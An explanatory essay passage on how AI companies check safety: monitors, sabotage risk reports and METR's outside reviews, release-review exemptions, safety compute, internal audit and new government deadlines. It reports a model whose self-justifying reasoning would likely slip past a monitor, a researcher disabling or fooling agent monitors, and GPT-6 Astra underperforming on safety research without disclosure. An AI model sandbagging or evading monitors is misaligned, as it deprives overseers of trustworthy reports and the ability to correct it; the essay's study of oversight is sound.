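The same incidents exposed a weakness in automatic second checks. Anthropic uses a program to look for misbehaviour in records of its models' work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents, because Mythos 5 had argued in its reasoning that its actions were acceptable. As in a nurse's primed double-check, the second check would have been made with the first judgement already in view.

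### Who reviews the risk reports

Anthropic also writes reports on the risk that its models will deliberately undermine the company or its safety work. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from the company's models at the time as very low but not negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an outside one. Anthropic published both reviews with the report, so readers can see who was responsible for the argument and who for checking it.

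The internal reviewers could ask colleagues about anything that seemed wrong, but they worked for the same company as the authors and probably shared many of their assumptions. METR is less likely to share them, but it relies on the access Anthropic gives it, which has varied a great deal.

| METR's review | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material |
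| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | The unredacted report and other material |
| Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, September 2026 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus ten working days with the model |
| Part of the August 2026 risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report alone |
| Investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, agreed by September 2026 | Wide access to transcripts, and to employees who may share confidential information |

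METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For Opus 4.6, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, from February and March. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve it in places.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all of which came from Anthropic. METR wasn't paid, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary. This is uncomfortably close to the oversight at Y-12, where federal reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments.

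*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review of its August risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that a company allows, so one unredacted review is weak evidence that the veto does no harm. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

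Reviewers can find more when they have access to a company's internal systems. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. Anthropic's written description of the monitors would not have revealed either finding.

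Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude. This can find errors with little effort, but it is poor protection against the risk the report covers, because if Claude were hiding a harmful aim, its review could not be trusted to reveal it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were described as safety research, and did not disclose this. That is a good reason to repeat safety research with a different model.

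### Who decides that a check is needed

A second check can also fail because nobody has settled when it applies. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's approval, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

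This account is second-hand and comes from material that Murati gave Sutskever for his memo about Altman. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer, or the lawyer may have forgotten an ambiguous remark. Either way, a written rule could have settled their disagreement, and the person who wants to release a model should not also decide whether it needs a review.

Exempting models from safety review can let through more unsafe models than reviewers' mistakes do. Suppose a safety board approves 10% of the unsafe models it reviews, but 20% of unsafe models are exempt from review. Then 28% of unsafe models get through. Adding a second board that errs independently, and requiring both to approve, would reduce that share only to about 21%, because neither board sees the exempt models. Ending the exemptions would reduce it to 10% without a second board.

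The safest rule is probably to send every new model to the board for review unless the board itself waives it. This would create needless work when the change is small, but it would make clear who made the decision.

### Competing for chips and dates

Most of the public conflict over safety at AI companies comes from competing priorities rather than from giving two teams the same task. Safety and capabilities teams compete for the same chips, as OpenAI's Research and Applied divisions do, and one may want to delay a release that the other wants to finish.

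In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. People who worked on the team or closely with it later told the *New Yorker* that the team had received 1–2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI disputes this.

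The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If its computing power had tripled, for example, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. The promise also did not specify how much the team would get in its first year. These terms could explain some of the gap, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would show how much.

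Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team.

Release dates cause similar trouble. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people under pressure to meet a date will skimp on testing.

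A second safety team would not have fixed the shortage of computing power or testing time. If Superalignment really received 2% of the company's computing power, splitting it into two independent teams would have left each with 1%. Two teams given one week to test GPT-4o might have found more problems than one team, but neither would have had time to look for problems that take longer to appear. A company has to give its safety work enough time and computing power before it can gain much from duplicating it.

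### Where to put the safety staff

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would integrate the members of its Superalignment team more deeply into its other research. Safety staff who work alongside the people building a model or product can learn about a problem while it is still easy to fix, and they don't need anyone's permission to see the work. But they usually answer to a manager who wants to finish on time. After months of work on a design, they may also find it as hard to doubt as its designers do.

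A separate team with the power to block a release doesn't depend on that manager. Since September 2024, OpenAI has had a board committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Such a body may see the model too late to do anything but accept a flaw or hold up a launch that hundreds of people are waiting for. A veto also does little good if the people who hold it rely entirely on test results from the team that wants to launch. On Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, a safety lead who could change anyone's work did more good than reviewers.

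In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should add a team of internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors. They would examine whether the company's safety procedures work, without repeating every test of a model. At OpenAI, for example, internal auditors might have checked whether every new model went to the joint safety board and who had granted any exceptions.

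Schuett also thinks internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give employees somewhere to report concerns. OpenAI's directors could have benefited from both in 2023, when they relied instead on a largely second-hand memo from Sutskever. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors may fail to recognize a bad procedure. Bad procedures are especially hard to recognize in AI, where few people know what a good procedure looks like.

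In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would put outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, along with mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. METR's weeks inside Anthropic suggest that such evaluators could find things that a document would never reveal. A law would also make it harder for a company to withdraw access. In September 2026, eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest model from AISI's pre-release testing, after pausing some outside cybersecurity tests because of the July incident. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about tests that had reached real people, but the decision shows how easily a company can exclude an outside evaluator.

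Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to think like its staff, or hope to work there. Moving them between companies every year or two would help, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time. The auditing experiment suggests that rotation would be worthwhile only if the new evaluators could see the training data and the model's internals.

These arrangements would catch different mistakes, and a large company could afford all of them. As a first step, a written rule requiring every new model to be reviewed by people who don't report to its developers would probably give the most protection for the money. The rule needs no new technique, and it would make the other arrangements more useful.

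### The December deadline

The US government has begun to ask AI companies for some of this safety work. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

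As of December 5, neither deadline had passed, so it was too early to judge whether the companies had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety staff and use outside evaluators, and may have little to do beyond signing a contract. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Until those standards exist, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reads only the documents the company chooses to provide.
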